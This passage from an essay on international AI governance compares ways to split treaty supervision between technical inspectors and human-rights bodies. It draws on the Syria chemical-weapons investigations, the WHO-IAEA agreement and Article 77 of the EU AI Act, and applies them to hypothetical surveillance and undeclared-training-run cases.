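Giving interested parties votes can also let them block supervision. In 2012 the employers' group at the International Labour Organization disputed the jurists' view that the convention on freedom of association protects the right to strike, and the Conference committee could not agree on any cases to examine that year. The Governing Body did not ask the International Court of Justice to settle the question until November 2023. AI companies with votes could similarly obstruct a body that supervises bans on certain uses of AI.

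### How measurement can displace judgement

The Fukushima dispute also illustrates how a technical standard can replace a legal one. Under the law of the sea, a release through a pipeline from land does not count as dumping, so Japan's main duties are to control pollution, assess the effects and report on them. In *Precautionary Principle in Adjudicating Uncertainties*, Gim, Ulibarri and Feldman (2026) argue that monitoring and concentration limits therefore "become proxies for legality". They distinguish gaps in knowledge that more data can fill from uncertainty about effects over decades, which more data may not resolve. They want international courts to take precaution into account in such cases.

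Their argument applies better to AI surveillance than to the water, in my view of the evidence the IAEA has published about doses.

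## How have split mandates worked elsewhere?

A treaty can split its mandate so that engineers don't have to judge rights and judges don't have to test software. One body can establish the technical facts while another decides what they mean, or each can supervise its own set of duties. Governments tried a split mandate after chemical attacks in Syria, where three bodies investigated the same events and published their reasoning. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the IAEA have shared work on radiation and health since 1959. The EU's AI Act divides AI supervision among product regulators, rights bodies and the European Commission.

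### Chemical weapons in Syria

The OPCW mostly inspects chemical plants, but in 2014 its director-general set up a fact-finding mission to investigate reports of chlorine attacks in Syria. He agreed on its terms with the Syrian government by letter. Its members could establish whether chemical weapons had been used but not who had used them, which probably made the mission easier for Syria and its ally Russia to accept.

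In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created another body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to name the perpetrators. Its three-person leadership panel could take up an incident once the fact-finders had determined that a chemical weapon had been used, or probably used, there. No government could veto that step.

When the panel decided to examine an incident in depth, it asked the OPCW for everything the fact-finders had collected. For the two incidents in its last report, published as the United Nations' *Letter dated 26 October 2017 from the Secretary-General* (2017), it received 2,554 files of documents, recordings, photographs and laboratory results. A memorandum between the two bodies governed how the panel's staff stored and handled this material. The OPCW also lent the panel three technical experts and let it use OPCW laboratories.

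Sharing files on this scale put witnesses at some risk. The OPCW (2017) reported that many of the people its fact-finders interviewed worried that their personal details would leave the organization without their knowledge. Its staff promised them anonymity and identified them only by number. The panel had confidentiality rules but no means of protecting a witness whose name got out.

### Three investigations of one attack

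On 4 April 2017 a nerve agent killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria held by armed opposition groups. The OPCW's advance team left within 24 hours for a neighbouring country where some victims had gone for treatment. Its members attended autopsies, took samples from living and dead victims, and interviewed survivors. They never reached the town, because the director-general thought the danger outweighed what they could still learn there. At the end of June they concluded that somebody had used sarin, or a very similar substance, as a weapon.

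The UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry on Syria, a group of independent investigators created in 2011, looked into the attack at the same time. Syria did not answer the commission's request for information and did not let it into the country. In its *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry* (2017), the commission found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped a sarin bomb at about 6.45 a.m., and called this a war crime.

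The joint mechanism reported last. Syria let the mechanism's staff into Damascus and Sha'irat, the airbase from which the United States said the plane had taken off. The mechanism considered eight explanations and narrowed them to a bomb from an aircraft or a device on the ground. Experts who studied images of the crater and the metal fragments in it thought an aerial bomb was much more likely. A laboratory study then found that the sarin had most likely been made with an ingredient from Syria's original stockpile.

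| | OPCW fact-finders | Human Rights Council's commission | Joint mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Did somebody use a chemical weapon? | Who broke the law, and which law? | Who used the weapon? |
| Access | Not to the town | None to Syria | Damascus and the airbase, not the town |
| Evidence of its own | Samples, autopsies, interviews | 43 interviews, satellite images, photographs of bomb parts | 17 more witnesses, flight records, crater analysis, study of the sarin's ingredients |
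| Finding | Sarin or a similar substance, used as a weapon | "Reasonable grounds" to blame Syria for war crimes; at least 83 dead | "Confident" that Syria was responsible; could not verify the number of dead |
| Date of report | 29 June 2017 | 8 August 2017 | 26 October 2017 |

The three reports support one another more strongly on some points than on others. The commission and the panel both started from the fact-finders' samples on sarin, so their agreement about the chemical adds little. They relied largely on separate witnesses and methods to investigate the aircraft, so their agreement there carries more weight. Russian and Syrian officials maintained that Syrian planes had hit a rebel chemical depot at about 11.30 a.m. The commission pointed out that victims had appeared hours earlier, and that an explosion would have burnt off most of the sarin in a depot. Forensic analysts working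 for the panel authenticated video of the explosions and found that it was filmed between 6.42 and 6.52 a.m.

The split also let each body find things the others would probably have missed. Only investigators with access to the chemistry of Syria's stockpile could trace the sarin to it. The commission interviewed doctors and learned that air strikes had wrecked the area's best-equipped hospital two days before the attack, and that most of the remaining stocks of one antidote had expired. Hospitals had stopped preparing for sarin after the UN and the OPCW removed Syria's declared weapons in 2013 and 2014 and officials announced that none were left. The rights investigators thus recorded how an overconfident technical finding had left patients worse off.

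By March 2017 the commission had documented 25 chemical attacks in Syria and blamed government forces for 20 of them. The joint mechanism attributed six in its whole existence, four to the government and two to a non-state armed group, according to *Chemical and biological security threats*, a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The difference is due partly to the standard of proof and partly to the rule that the mechanism had to wait for the OPCW.

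All three bodies were slow. The fact-finders took twelve weeks just to report that sarin had been used, whereas the United States fired cruise missiles at Sha'irat three days after the attack.

### How the joint mechanism ended

The Security Council had created the mechanism for one year and renewed it for another in November 2016, even though the mechanism had by then blamed Syria for three chlorine attacks. Russia and China blocked sanctions over those attacks in February 2017. On 24 October, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out, Russia vetoed a further renewal, arguing that the Council should read the report first. After the report came out, Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew the mandate in mid-November, and the mechanism closed.

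Russia's main complaint was that the investigators had not visited the town or taken samples at the airbase. The panel had explained that somebody had filled the crater with concrete, that a terrorist group controlled the town, and that a search for traces of a single bomb at a large airbase would have been very unlikely to succeed. These seem good reasons, but a body that works at a distance will always be open to this objection. The panel also could not compel anyone to hand over evidence. Only twelve states gave it information about the two cases, and Syria never sent the results of an internal inquiry it had announced a year earlier.

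The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to have the OPCW itself identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. This applied to cases where its fact-finders had confirmed an attack and the joint mechanism had not already reported. No state has a veto in the OPCW, and the new team did not need annual renewal. The members also told the OPCW to preserve its evidence and give it to the body that the UN General Assembly had set up in 2016 to prepare criminal cases on Syria.

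The new team's first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks on the town of al-Latamneh in March 2017. The commission of inquiry had already blamed it for two of the three in August 2017, but could not identify the chemical used in one of them, which the OPCW established was sarin. In April 2021 the convention's members responded to the technical finding with a mild penalty, suspending Syria's right to vote by 87 votes to 15.

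Russia and Syria refused to recognise the OPCW team set up to identify perpetrators, and accused the agency of taking sides. In 2019 somebody leaked an internal engineering assessment that cast doubt on the fact-finders' account of an attack on Douma, near Damascus, and Russia used it to try to discredit the whole agency. The OPCW stood by its findings, and the perpetrator team later blamed the Syrian air force for Douma as well. The agency's ordinary inspections elsewhere continued, so in this case it mostly kept its access after naming culprits. But Syria was a weak state, and a finding against a major power would be a harder test.

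A second investigator can also lead to contradictory statements. In May 2013 Carla Del Ponte, a member of the commission of inquiry, told a television interviewer that she strongly suspected rebels had used sarin. The next day the commission announced that it had reached no conclusive findings. Two bodies that share a subject should agree in advance who may speak about evidence still being checked.

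### The WHO and the IAEA

The 1959 agreement between the WHO and the IAEA divides responsibility for a subject, not for a single investigation. Under the agreement, whose text is in the IAEA's *Relations with Specialized Agencies* (1958), the WHO recognises that the IAEA has primary responsibility for research on atomic energy and its peaceful uses, but keeps its own right to work on health "in all its aspects". Each invites the other to its meetings as a non-voting participant, and both agree to avoid competing for staff or duplicating facilities.

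Two clauses have caused the trouble. The first requires that when either organisation plans a programme on a subject in which the other has a substantial interest, it "shall consult the other with a view to adjusting the matter by mutual agreement". The second lets either organisation withhold information if it judges that sharing it would break a confidence or "otherwise interfere with the orderly conduct of its operations".

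Campaigners believe these clauses silence the WHO. Boyer writes in *At atom's mercy* that the agreement stops the WHO from reporting diseases that radiation causes. The article is about a protest outside the WHO's headquarters, where more than 300 people had taken turns standing every working day over seven years. The campaigners distrust an arrangement in which a health agency must consult an agency that exists partly to promote nuclear power. Their best-known example is a 1995 WHO conference in Geneva on the health effects of the Chernobyl accident. The WHO published some of the papers but never the full proceedings, and Hiroshi Nakajima, who led the WHO at the time, later suggested on film that the IAEA's involvement was the reason.

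The WHO has replied that its agreement with the IAEA resembles those it has with other UN organisations, and neither places it under the IAEA nor limits its independence. The wording supports the WHO on the legal point, because it requires consultation but not consent, and either side can end the agreement at the end of any year if it gives notice by 30 June.

The WHO has also published findings that were awkward for the nuclear industry. In 2005 a group of UN bodies that included the IAEA and the WHO estimated that Chernobyl might eventually kill up to 4,000 of the people who received the highest doses. A year later the WHO's cancer research agency published an estimate of about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065. The two figures cover different populations, but a gagged organisation would probably not have published the larger one. In 2013 the WHO estimated that infants in the most contaminated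 places near Fukushima faced a higher lifetime risk of some cancers, and Japanese officials complained that it had exaggerated the risk.

The charge that the agreement silenced the WHO is therefore too strong, but critics can fairly complain that it sets no deadline for consultation, does not require anyone to publish what the two sides said, and names nobody to settle disagreements. If WHO staff quietly dropped a study after talking to the IAEA, no outsider would find out. The confidentiality clause has a similar weakness, since the organisation that holds the information decides whether it may withhold it. Because neither campaigners nor the WHO can show whether studies have been suppressed, suspicion has damaged trust in the WHO for decades.

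### Rights bodies and regulators under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies on market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check whether products on sale comply with the law. They can test AI systems, but most know little about discrimination or free expression. Article 77 connects them to national bodies with that expertise, such as equality bodies, data protection authorities and human rights commissions.

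Each member state had to name its Article 77 bodies by 2 November 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that Italy and Hungary still had not done so six months later, and that the number of bodies varied by country. Ireland named nine.

Suppose that women complain to an equality body about software that screens job applications. Once the rules for such systems apply, the case could go as follows:

1. The equality body asks the regulator for the documentation that the Act requires the software's maker or user to keep.
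2. The regulator must hand it over without undue delay. If it does not have the documents, it asks the company for them.
3. If the documents do not settle whether the software breaks equality law, the body can send the regulator a reasoned request for technical tests. The regulator must organise them within a reasonable time and "with the close involvement" of the body that asked, according to *Article 77* (2024), a chapter on the provision.
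4. The equality body uses the results under its own law, for example to support a court case. The regulator can separately order the company to correct the software or take it off the market.

A regulator that identifies a risk to fundamental rights must also inform the Article 77 bodies and cooperate with them. In its letter *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) asked for more precise rules, under which regulators would pass on urgent warnings by the next working day and refer cases before deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It also argued that documents lawyers cannot understand should count as insufficient, which would give a rights body grounds to ask for tests.

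### The 2026 amendment

The original Article 77 of the European Union's AI Act did not specify where a rights body had to send its requests, so it could arguably go straight to the company. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments dated 8 July, sends requests through the regulator.

Rights bodies had objected to the change. The Irish commission feared that regulators would become gatekeepers. In March 2026 the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions warned of delays, filtered information and dependence on the regulators' capacity and goodwill. They added that the change might conflict with another EU law, which guarantees equality bodies effective access to the information they need to establish discrimination. Dutch senators received the networks' warning with *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a submission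 from the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

The legislators still require rights bodies to go through the regulator, but they softened the rule. Rights bodies keep any power they already have under other laws to question companies directly, and the amended article is no longer limited to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. A data protection authority loses little, because the GDPR already lets it demand documents and enter premises, but an equality body with weak investigative powers of its own may now depend on the regulator for nearly everything.

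No authority appears to have reported using Article 77 yet, and there would be little documentation to request. The same amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including the duty to keep technical documentation, until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make many of their older systems comply. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights was preparing a meeting with Article 77 bodies about the difficulties of oversight in spring 2026 (FRA, 2026).

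Even when the rules apply, Article 77 would be of little use in Case A. It gives access to documents created under the Act, and a police force running a banned travel score is unlikely to have written any. Police systems that the Act allows go into a restricted part of the EU's register, which Article 77 bodies cannot consult directly. However, the Act requires the regulator for police AI to be a data protection authority or a similarly independent body, so one institution may hold both the technical powers and the rights expertise in that field.

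### Where the AI Office comes in

The Commission's AI Office, rather than national regulators, supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. The July amendments also gave the AI Office sole charge of applications that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines.

As exceptions, national authorities still supervise AI provided by police forces, border agencies and banks, and AI for critical infrastructure and the courts. They also supervise most organisations that only use a model. If a police force bought a commercial chatbot and used it to profile suspects, the AI Office would supervise the developer and a national regulator would supervise the police.

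For the applications it supervises, the AI Office can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and order a company to give access to its system. It may need a court's permission for an inspection. When the inspection involves a public authority's data, the national regulator must assist. A national regulator that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must reply within four months, giving reasons if it refuses.

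The EU AI Act divides supervision carefully, but safety and rights still overlap. The Act counts harm to fundamental rights among the systemic risks of the most capable models, so the AI Office has to consider rights as well. The Office is also less independent than the rights bodies because it belongs to the Commission, which promotes Europe's AI industry too.

The amendments leave unclear whether an equality body can obtain documents from the AI Office. The AI Office has the role of a market surveillance authority for the applications it supervises, which suggests that an equality body could ask it for them. But the AI Office may use what it collects in its investigations only for the purposes of the AI Act, and an equality body would want the documents to enforce equality law. A company could cite that restriction to resist disclosure.

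### Conditions for a working split

Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the EU's arrangement has hardly begun, but the same four conditions explain much of what worked and what failed.

| | Joint mechanism, 2015–2017 | OPCW team, since 2018 | WHO and IAEA | EU Article 77 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duty to share evidence | OPCW opened its files | Yes, including with UN investigators | Weak: each may withhold | Yes, through the regulator |
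| Trigger | OPCW finding, but the Council had to renew the mandate | OPCW finding | None | Request from the rights body |
| Who decides | The panel on blame, the Council on consequences | The team on blame, member states on consequences | Nobody | The regulator on the product, courts on discrimination |
| Funding | UN budget and donations | OPCW budget | Separate budgets | Separate, but the Act secures only the regulators' |

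The duty to share evidence worked best where the receiving body could ask for everything and check it again. The joint mechanism re-examined the fact-finders' material and questioned new witnesses, so it did not simply repeat their mistakes. Sharing also needs limits, because witnesses have to know which other bodies will see their names and companies have to know that their trade secrets will stay protected. The Act applies the same confidentiality rules to rights bodies as to regulators, which is better than the WHO agreement's approach of letting the holder of the secrets decide.

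A referral process is only safe from a veto if the body that receives the cases is safe from one too. Russia could not stop the fact-finders from sending a case to the joint mechanism, so it vetoed the mechanism's renewal. The OPCW team has lasted longer because member states gave it no expiry date and a large majority could outvote the objectors. Article 77 of the EU AI Act requires the regulator to organise the tests, but only within "a reasonable time", which is vague enough for a reluctant or overworked regulator to delay them for months.

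Split mandates work better when the law specifies who has final authority over each question. The joint mechanism's panel had clear authority to decide who was responsible. The Security Council then had to decide how to respond, and it took no action. Under Article 77, the regulator rules on the product and a court can rule on discrimination, so neither has to wait for the other. They could reach different results, for instance if a system meets every technical requirement but still discriminates unlawfully. The Act provides for this by letting a regulator, after consulting the Article 77 bodies, demand changes to a compliant system that endangers fundamental rights. The WHO's agreement with the IAEA gives nobody final authority, so a disagreement can only end in silence or in termination of the agreement.

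The evidence for separate funding is the thinnest. In November 2018 Russia opposed the OPCW budget that would pay for the new team, but members approved it 99 to 27. A consensus rule would have given Russia another veto. The WHO has always had its own budget yet spends little on radiation, so a separate budget does not guarantee that anyone will do the work.

Europe's rights bodies may face the same problem. The Act requires governments to fund their market surveillance authorities properly, and the July amendments promise adequate resources for the AI Office. Neither does the same for Article 77 bodies. Separate EU directives entitle equality bodies to adequate resources, but they don't cover human rights commissions without an equality mandate. An equality body without an engineer can still request a test, but it will struggle to tell whether the regulator has tested for the right thing.

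## How could a split mandate work for AI?

Negotiators could split supervision of a combined AI regime in four main ways, which differ in who employs the engineers, who applies the law, and whether one institution depends on another for evidence.

- A single agency would have one director, one budget and one governing council of states. Its technical division would inspect data centres and test models, and its rights division would investigate banned uses. Kirchschläger's proposed agency comes closest to this.
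- Twin bodies would share a treaty but little else. An inspectorate would supervise the catastrophic-risk prohibitions and a rights committee would supervise the use bans. Each would have its own staff, money and powers of entry, and the treaty would set rules for passing cases between them.
- A shared fact-finding service would employ the engineers for both kinds of case but would judge neither. It would report to a safety board on dangerous models and to a rights panel on banned uses.
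- Audited national supervisors would inspect for both kinds of duty in their own countries. An international body would check their work, and could inspect for itself where they failed.

Two recent papers on AI auditing support separating fact-finding from judgement, though neither concerns treaties. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026), which is about governance inside firms, assigns different people to produce evidence, verify it and decide what follows from it, as financial auditing does. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, discuss the licensed private auditors that some American states have begun to recognise. They want these auditors to establish whether a system meets a set requirement, but not to decide which risks call for a regulator to step in.

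Scholefield and colleagues recommend something close to audited national supervisors for dangerous models. An international network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of models, information security and company governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Their proposal does not cover bans on particular uses of AI.

| Function | Single agency | Twin bodies | Shared service | Audited national supervisors |
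| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interpreting the rules | The agency's legal office | Each body, for its own duties | Safety board and rights panel, each for its own duties | The international body, in guidance to national supervisors |
| Gathering facts | Both divisions | Inspectorate on models, committee's investigators on uses | The service, though the rights panel also hears witnesses | National supervisors, with international spot checks |
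| Judging compliance | A panel inside the agency | Each body | Safety board and rights panel | National supervisors, subject to international review |
| Responding to breaches | The agency gives orders, its council imposes sanctions | Each body gives orders, a conference of states imposes sanctions | Board and panel give orders, a conference of states imposes sanctions | National regulators, with pressure from other states |
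| Hearing complaints | One complaints office | Committee hears residents, inspectorate hears employees | One registry forwards each complaint | National supervisors, then the international body |

No government has published rules for running both kinds of case through any of these designs. The allocations in the table and the steps below are therefore extrapolations, except where a law, precedent or proposal is cited for them. They assume the state concerned has accepted both kinds of duty.

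### Case A: the travel score

A single agency would handle Case A like this:

1. A resident writes to the complaints office, which can open a case without asking any government.
2. The agency orders the police to freeze their records, then sends engineers and rights investigators together.
3. The engineers report whether the cameras feed the score and whom the system has flagged. The investigators report what residents lost and what the police say in defence.
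4. A panel inside the agency decides whether the score falls under the ban.
5. The agency orders the police to disconnect the score from ticket sales, tell residents why they were refused and compensate them. If the police do not comply, the governing council considers sanctions.

The main advantage is the joint visit, where an engineer who finds an odd field in the database can ask the investigator next to her what residents have said about it. The drawback is that one director is responsible for both the evidence and the verdict. That director also needs the government's cooperation for the next model inspection, and so has a reason to be lenient with its police.

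With twin bodies, the resident would write to the rights committee, and the committee's own engineers would examine the police servers. The committee would then decide the complaint and order a remedy without waiting for another body. It would need enough technical staff, and could still encounter software it could not analyse. The treaty could let it request tests from the inspectorate, as Article 77 of the EU's AI Act lets equality bodies request them from regulators.

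With a shared service, the registry would forward the complaint to the rights panel, which would send the service written questions. The service would visit the police, report its answers and list what it had not examined. The panel would hear the residents itself, then decide. Much would depend on the questions, as it did in the IAEA's Fukushima review, so the panel would need at least one engineer to draft them. It would also need the right to send the service back to investigate further.

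Whichever body decides, stopping the system is only part of the remedy. The Institute for Human Rights and Business's *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) argues that people harmed by AI need effective remedy and that present rules for companies rarely guarantee it. In Case A, an effective remedy would also include correcting the records, since another agency may have copied the scores.

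### Case B: the undeclared training run

The designs differ less in Case B, because engineers do most of the work in all of them.

| Step | Single agency | Twin bodies | Shared service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | An employee tells the complaints office | An employee tells the inspectorate | An employee tells the registry, which informs the safety board |
| Access | Technical division enters the data centre | Inspectorate enters the data centre | Service enters at the board's request |
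| Report | Compute used, test results, signs of concealment | The same, to the inspectorate's own decision panel | The same, to the safety board |
| Decision | Panel inside the agency | Inspectorate's panel | Safety board |
| Remedy | Halt order, then a fine or sanctions by the council | Halt order, then sanctions by the conference of states | Halt order by the board, then sanctions by the conference of states |

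Inspectors would first have to find the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests borrowing the IAEA's practice of checking facilities against their declared designs, to find hidden rooms that could hold an undeclared cluster. Suppliers' records could also help, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. A frozen set of compute records could then show whether the run crossed the threshold, probably well before anyone could judge the model itself.

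That delay matters for the shared service because its inspectors can investigate but cannot give orders. Somebody could copy model weights to another site before the safety board can meet. The lead inspector should therefore be able to freeze the model for a short period, perhaps 14 days, which only the board could extend. This slightly blurs the line between fact-finding and judgement, but the inspector would still not decide whether anyone broke a rule.

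Case B also raises rights questions. The employee may lose her job, and the company may believe that inspectors have misread the threshold. A rights committee separate from the inspectorate could hear both complaints more credibly than a rights division, which would be judging its colleagues.

### If national supervisors did the work

If audited national supervisors handled complaints, the resident in Case A would complain to an inspectorate that her own government had appointed. The employee in Case B might have to report to an authority that regards her employer as a national champion. The international body would need to accept either complaint directly if the national supervisor had not acted within, say, six months.

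National supervision could be uneven, as it is in the United States. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but only for catastrophic risk. California has created an official designation for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. An international auditor would have to decide whether such laws together amounted to supervision of either kind of duty.

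The closest working precedent is in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the national authorities that license airlines but does not inspect the airlines itself. In 2015 it publicly flagged Thailand's regulator for serious shortcomings, and Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights until the problems were fixed. Thailand overhauled its regulator, and ICAO removed the flag in 2017. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in 2023, in which an international body would certify countries' regulation and other states would refuse imports whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. The threat of import bans would work well against an exporter of AI products but would do much less to restrain a police force that sells nothing abroad.

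### A mixed case

Suppose inspectors visit a data centre to check a declared frontier model and confirm that a rack of chips is only running an existing model, not training a new one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) makes this check the starting point of chip monitoring and would initially give inspectors continuing physical access. An inspector samples the jobs on the rack and finds that the model breaks no safety rule, but that an interior ministry account is using it to read residents' private messages and rank the writers by political loyalty.

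Developers and governments already argue over such uses. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes how the US Department of Defense clashed with Anthropic in early 2026 after the company's chief executive asked the military not to use its Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. A company in that position might welcome an inspector's discovery of such uses, or might fear losing its largest customer.

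If the treaty required safety inspectors to report everything they saw, the regime could end up with fewer safety checks and still not expose human rights abuses. Suppose ten states host frontier models and three use them to spy on their residents. Those three would have the strongest reason to keep inspectors out. If they did, inspectors would see only the seven states with no surveillance to report, and the regime would lose its safety checks in the other three.

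If inspectors instead had to keep quiet about grave violations, governments would be more willing to let them in. But the regime's own officials would then be concealing violations they knew about, which is hard to reconcile with Buchanan and Keohane's requirement of institutional integrity. Some inspectors would leak what they saw, and governments would expect that, so the promise of silence would gain less access than it seems to.

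A limited notice is a compromise between these:

1. The inspector does not search for banned uses. If she comes across one, she records where and when, and seals the log on site so that nobody can alter it.
2. An evidence officer, who answers to neither the safety side nor the rights side, checks that she found it during the agreed inspection and that it points to a banned use.
3. The officer sends the rights body a notice naming the ministry and the suspected use, without any details of the model or the data centre's security.
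4. The rights body opens its own case against the ministry, using its own powers of entry, and asks for the sealed log. The ministry can reply before anyone decides.
5. The safety inspection continues separately.

American police follow a comparable rule, the plain view doctrine. Officers may seize obvious evidence they come across while lawfully on the premises, but may not use it as an excuse to search for more.

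Step 4 is necessary because a partial look at one job does not support a finding. Kalkar and colleagues argue that an auditor's conclusion should apply only to the version, uses and conditions examined. The model's passing its safety test therefore does not show whether the ministry may lawfully use it, and the inspector, who examined a rack of chips, cannot rule on surveillance.

The notice would work differently in each design. In a single agency, the evidence officer would probably report to the same director as the inspectors, so governments would have little reason to trust the separation. Twin bodies would offer the strongest separation, but an inspectorate worried about losing access might never send a notice. A government might suspect a shared service of gathering evidence for the rights panel on every visit, so the service would need separate teams for each kind of work. If national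 supervisors did the inspecting, the inspector and the ministry would have the same employer, so the inspector would need a protected way to contact the international body directly. The UN torture protocol already gives national prison inspectorates a right to such contact.

Engineers could also reduce what inspectors see. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) encourages states to build AI data centres away from military sites and other data centres, so that close monitoring exposes less. It also raises the possibility of AI systems that check sensitive records without revealing their contents, though both sides would have to trust the AI. Such measures would make safety inspections easier to accept, but inspectors would discover surveillance by accident less often, so bans on particular uses of AI could not rely on such discoveries.

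### Where each design is weakest

Secrecy and refusal of access are two likely failures in the mixed case. Three others are conflicting findings, competition for money, and states joining only half of the regime. The ratings are judgements about how exposed each design would be to these failures without any remedy.

| Failure | Single agency | Twin bodies | Shared service | Audited national supervisors |
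| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence withheld as secret | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Safety inspectors refused entry for fear of rights findings | High | Low | Medium | Low |
| Conflicting findings | Low | Medium | Medium | High, between countries |
| One mandate starving the other | High | Low | High | Medium |
| States joining only one half | Low, but some may join neither | High | Medium | Medium |

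### Rules for sharing evidence

Secrecy is partly a dispute about who controls publication. Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings have already arisen between AI companies and the independent evaluators they agreed to embed in September 2026. Between two international bodies, a treaty could reduce such disputes with a few rules:

- Each body has express permission to examine and question the other's evidence. Russia argued in 2018 that the OPCW had no right to evaluate the work of the joint mechanism on Syria, because the OPCW had not created it, according to the Russian Embassy in Nepal's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018). A clause in the treaty would remove that argument.
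- The body that holds evidence of a possible breach must notify the other within a fixed time, such as ten working days.
- A security-cleared reviewer from outside both bodies decides what is too secret to hand over. The holder can object but cannot decide.
- Evidence moves in stages, starting with a summary, then an edited copy, then a visit to read the original on the owner's premises. The requesting body has to explain why the earlier stage was not enough.
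- Witnesses choose in advance whether the other body may learn their names.
- Both bodies preserve what they collect for later investigators, as the OPCW has to do with its evidence on Syria.

These rules cannot help if inspectors never get in. Chatham House, the London policy institute, thinks China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights. IHRB wants any global arrangement to specify what leverage exists over companies that decline to take part. The treaty could treat a refusal like an inconclusive test, which would block release and further training. It could also let a rights panel draw conclusions from a refusal, as the European Court of Human Rights did when Russia would not deny using face recognition. A firewall makes both rules fairer, because a government that knows safety inspectors will not search for abuses has one less excuse to refuse them access.

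### Conflicting findings and competing budgets

Most apparent contradictions between a safety board and a rights panel would arise because they answer different questions. The board could clear a model that the panel forbids the police to use, and the company could obey both rulings. Their orders would be harder to reconcile. The board might order a company to delete a dangerous model that the panel needs as evidence for residents seeking compensation. The board might also want companies to keep long records of what users ask, so that inspectors can trace misuse, while the panel wants those records deleted to protect privacy.

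A joint panel, with two members from each side and a chair both accept, could settle such cases. It would decide only the shared facts and the conflicting orders, and each side would still reach its own legal conclusions. In the first example it could order the company to move the model to sealed storage under the inspectors' control, and in the second it could set a retention period. Members who disagreed would publish their reasons. A single agency would not need the panel, but outsiders might never learn that its two divisions had disagreed.

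Competition for money would be worst where both mandates use the same engineers. Suppose a shared service has 60 engineers who each work 44 weeks a year, which makes 2,640 engineer-weeks. A frontier inspection takes 60 engineer-weeks and an examination of a police system takes 12. If the safety board asks for 30 inspections, they use 1,800 engineer-weeks, which leaves enough for 70 examinations for the rights panel. If the board asks for 40 inspections, an increase of one-third, only 20 examinations are possible, a cut of more than two-thirds.

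These figures are invented, but the effect is likely because governments have stronger reasons to pay for inspections that protect them from one another. Reserving 30% of the engineers' time for use bans would guarantee 66 examinations a year. The treaty would have to fix the share, because a governing council could otherwise reduce it in any budget round. Two bodies with separate budgets would not compete for staff, but donors could still underfund the rights committee.

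### States that join only one half

A treaty could require states to accept both sets of duties or let them choose. Requiring both would prevent a government from accepting model inspections while refusing oversight of its surveillance, but it could drive away the states whose laboratories matter most. Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025) calls for an EU-led organisation whose core mission is to prevent catastrophe, and presents AI as a shared security risk. A government with an extensive surveillance system could join such a body more comfortably than one that also supervised its police.

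There is some evidence that states are already splitting into groups. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) scores fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions on their membership rules and priorities. Its index subtracts the emphasis on rights and safety from the emphasis on sovereignty, development and openness. The EU's AI Act scores −2, and China's proposed organisation, which has no values test for membership, scores +2. The researchers, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, interpret this as a second pole forming in AI governance. But the index adds rights and safety together, so it cannot show how many governments would accept safety duties without rights duties.

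Negotiators could let states choose which of the two sets of duties to accept, while giving them reasons to accept both. Only states that had accepted a set of duties would vote on how to supervise it, so a government that had not accepted the use bans could not vote to weaken them. Shared computing power, or seats on the governing council, could go only to states that had accepted both sets. A state could also accept one set first and promise to ratify the other within five years, though it might break that promise. The same rules would apply to a state without laboratories that wanted only the use bans.

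### Who reviews the supervisor?

Every design concentrates some power. A body that can halt a company's largest project or hold files on a government's surveillance could misuse that power, and member states may be willing to let it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal could enable some authoritarian misuse and that its verification could leak sensitive information, but they consider the present course riskier.

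Three kinds of outside check exist elsewhere. Auditors can examine spending and security every year. A separate review team can re-test a sample of cleared models and re-open a sample of rejected complaints, then publish the error rates. Companies and individuals also need someone independent to appeal to. The Security Council's blacklist of people linked to Al-Qaida is a useful model for appeals. An ombudsperson reviews requests for removal, and since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name takes effect after 60 days unless all members of the sanctions committee agree to keep it or one of them refers the case to the full Council. An AI treaty could treat a reviewer's recommendation to lift an order the same way, but without referral to the Council, because referral would bring back the veto. Orders about a dangerous model should stay in force during the 60 days.

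### One institution or several?

Before ChatGPT existed, scholars were already debating whether AI needs a central institution. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked for lessons in the history of trade and environmental treaties and found strong arguments on both sides.

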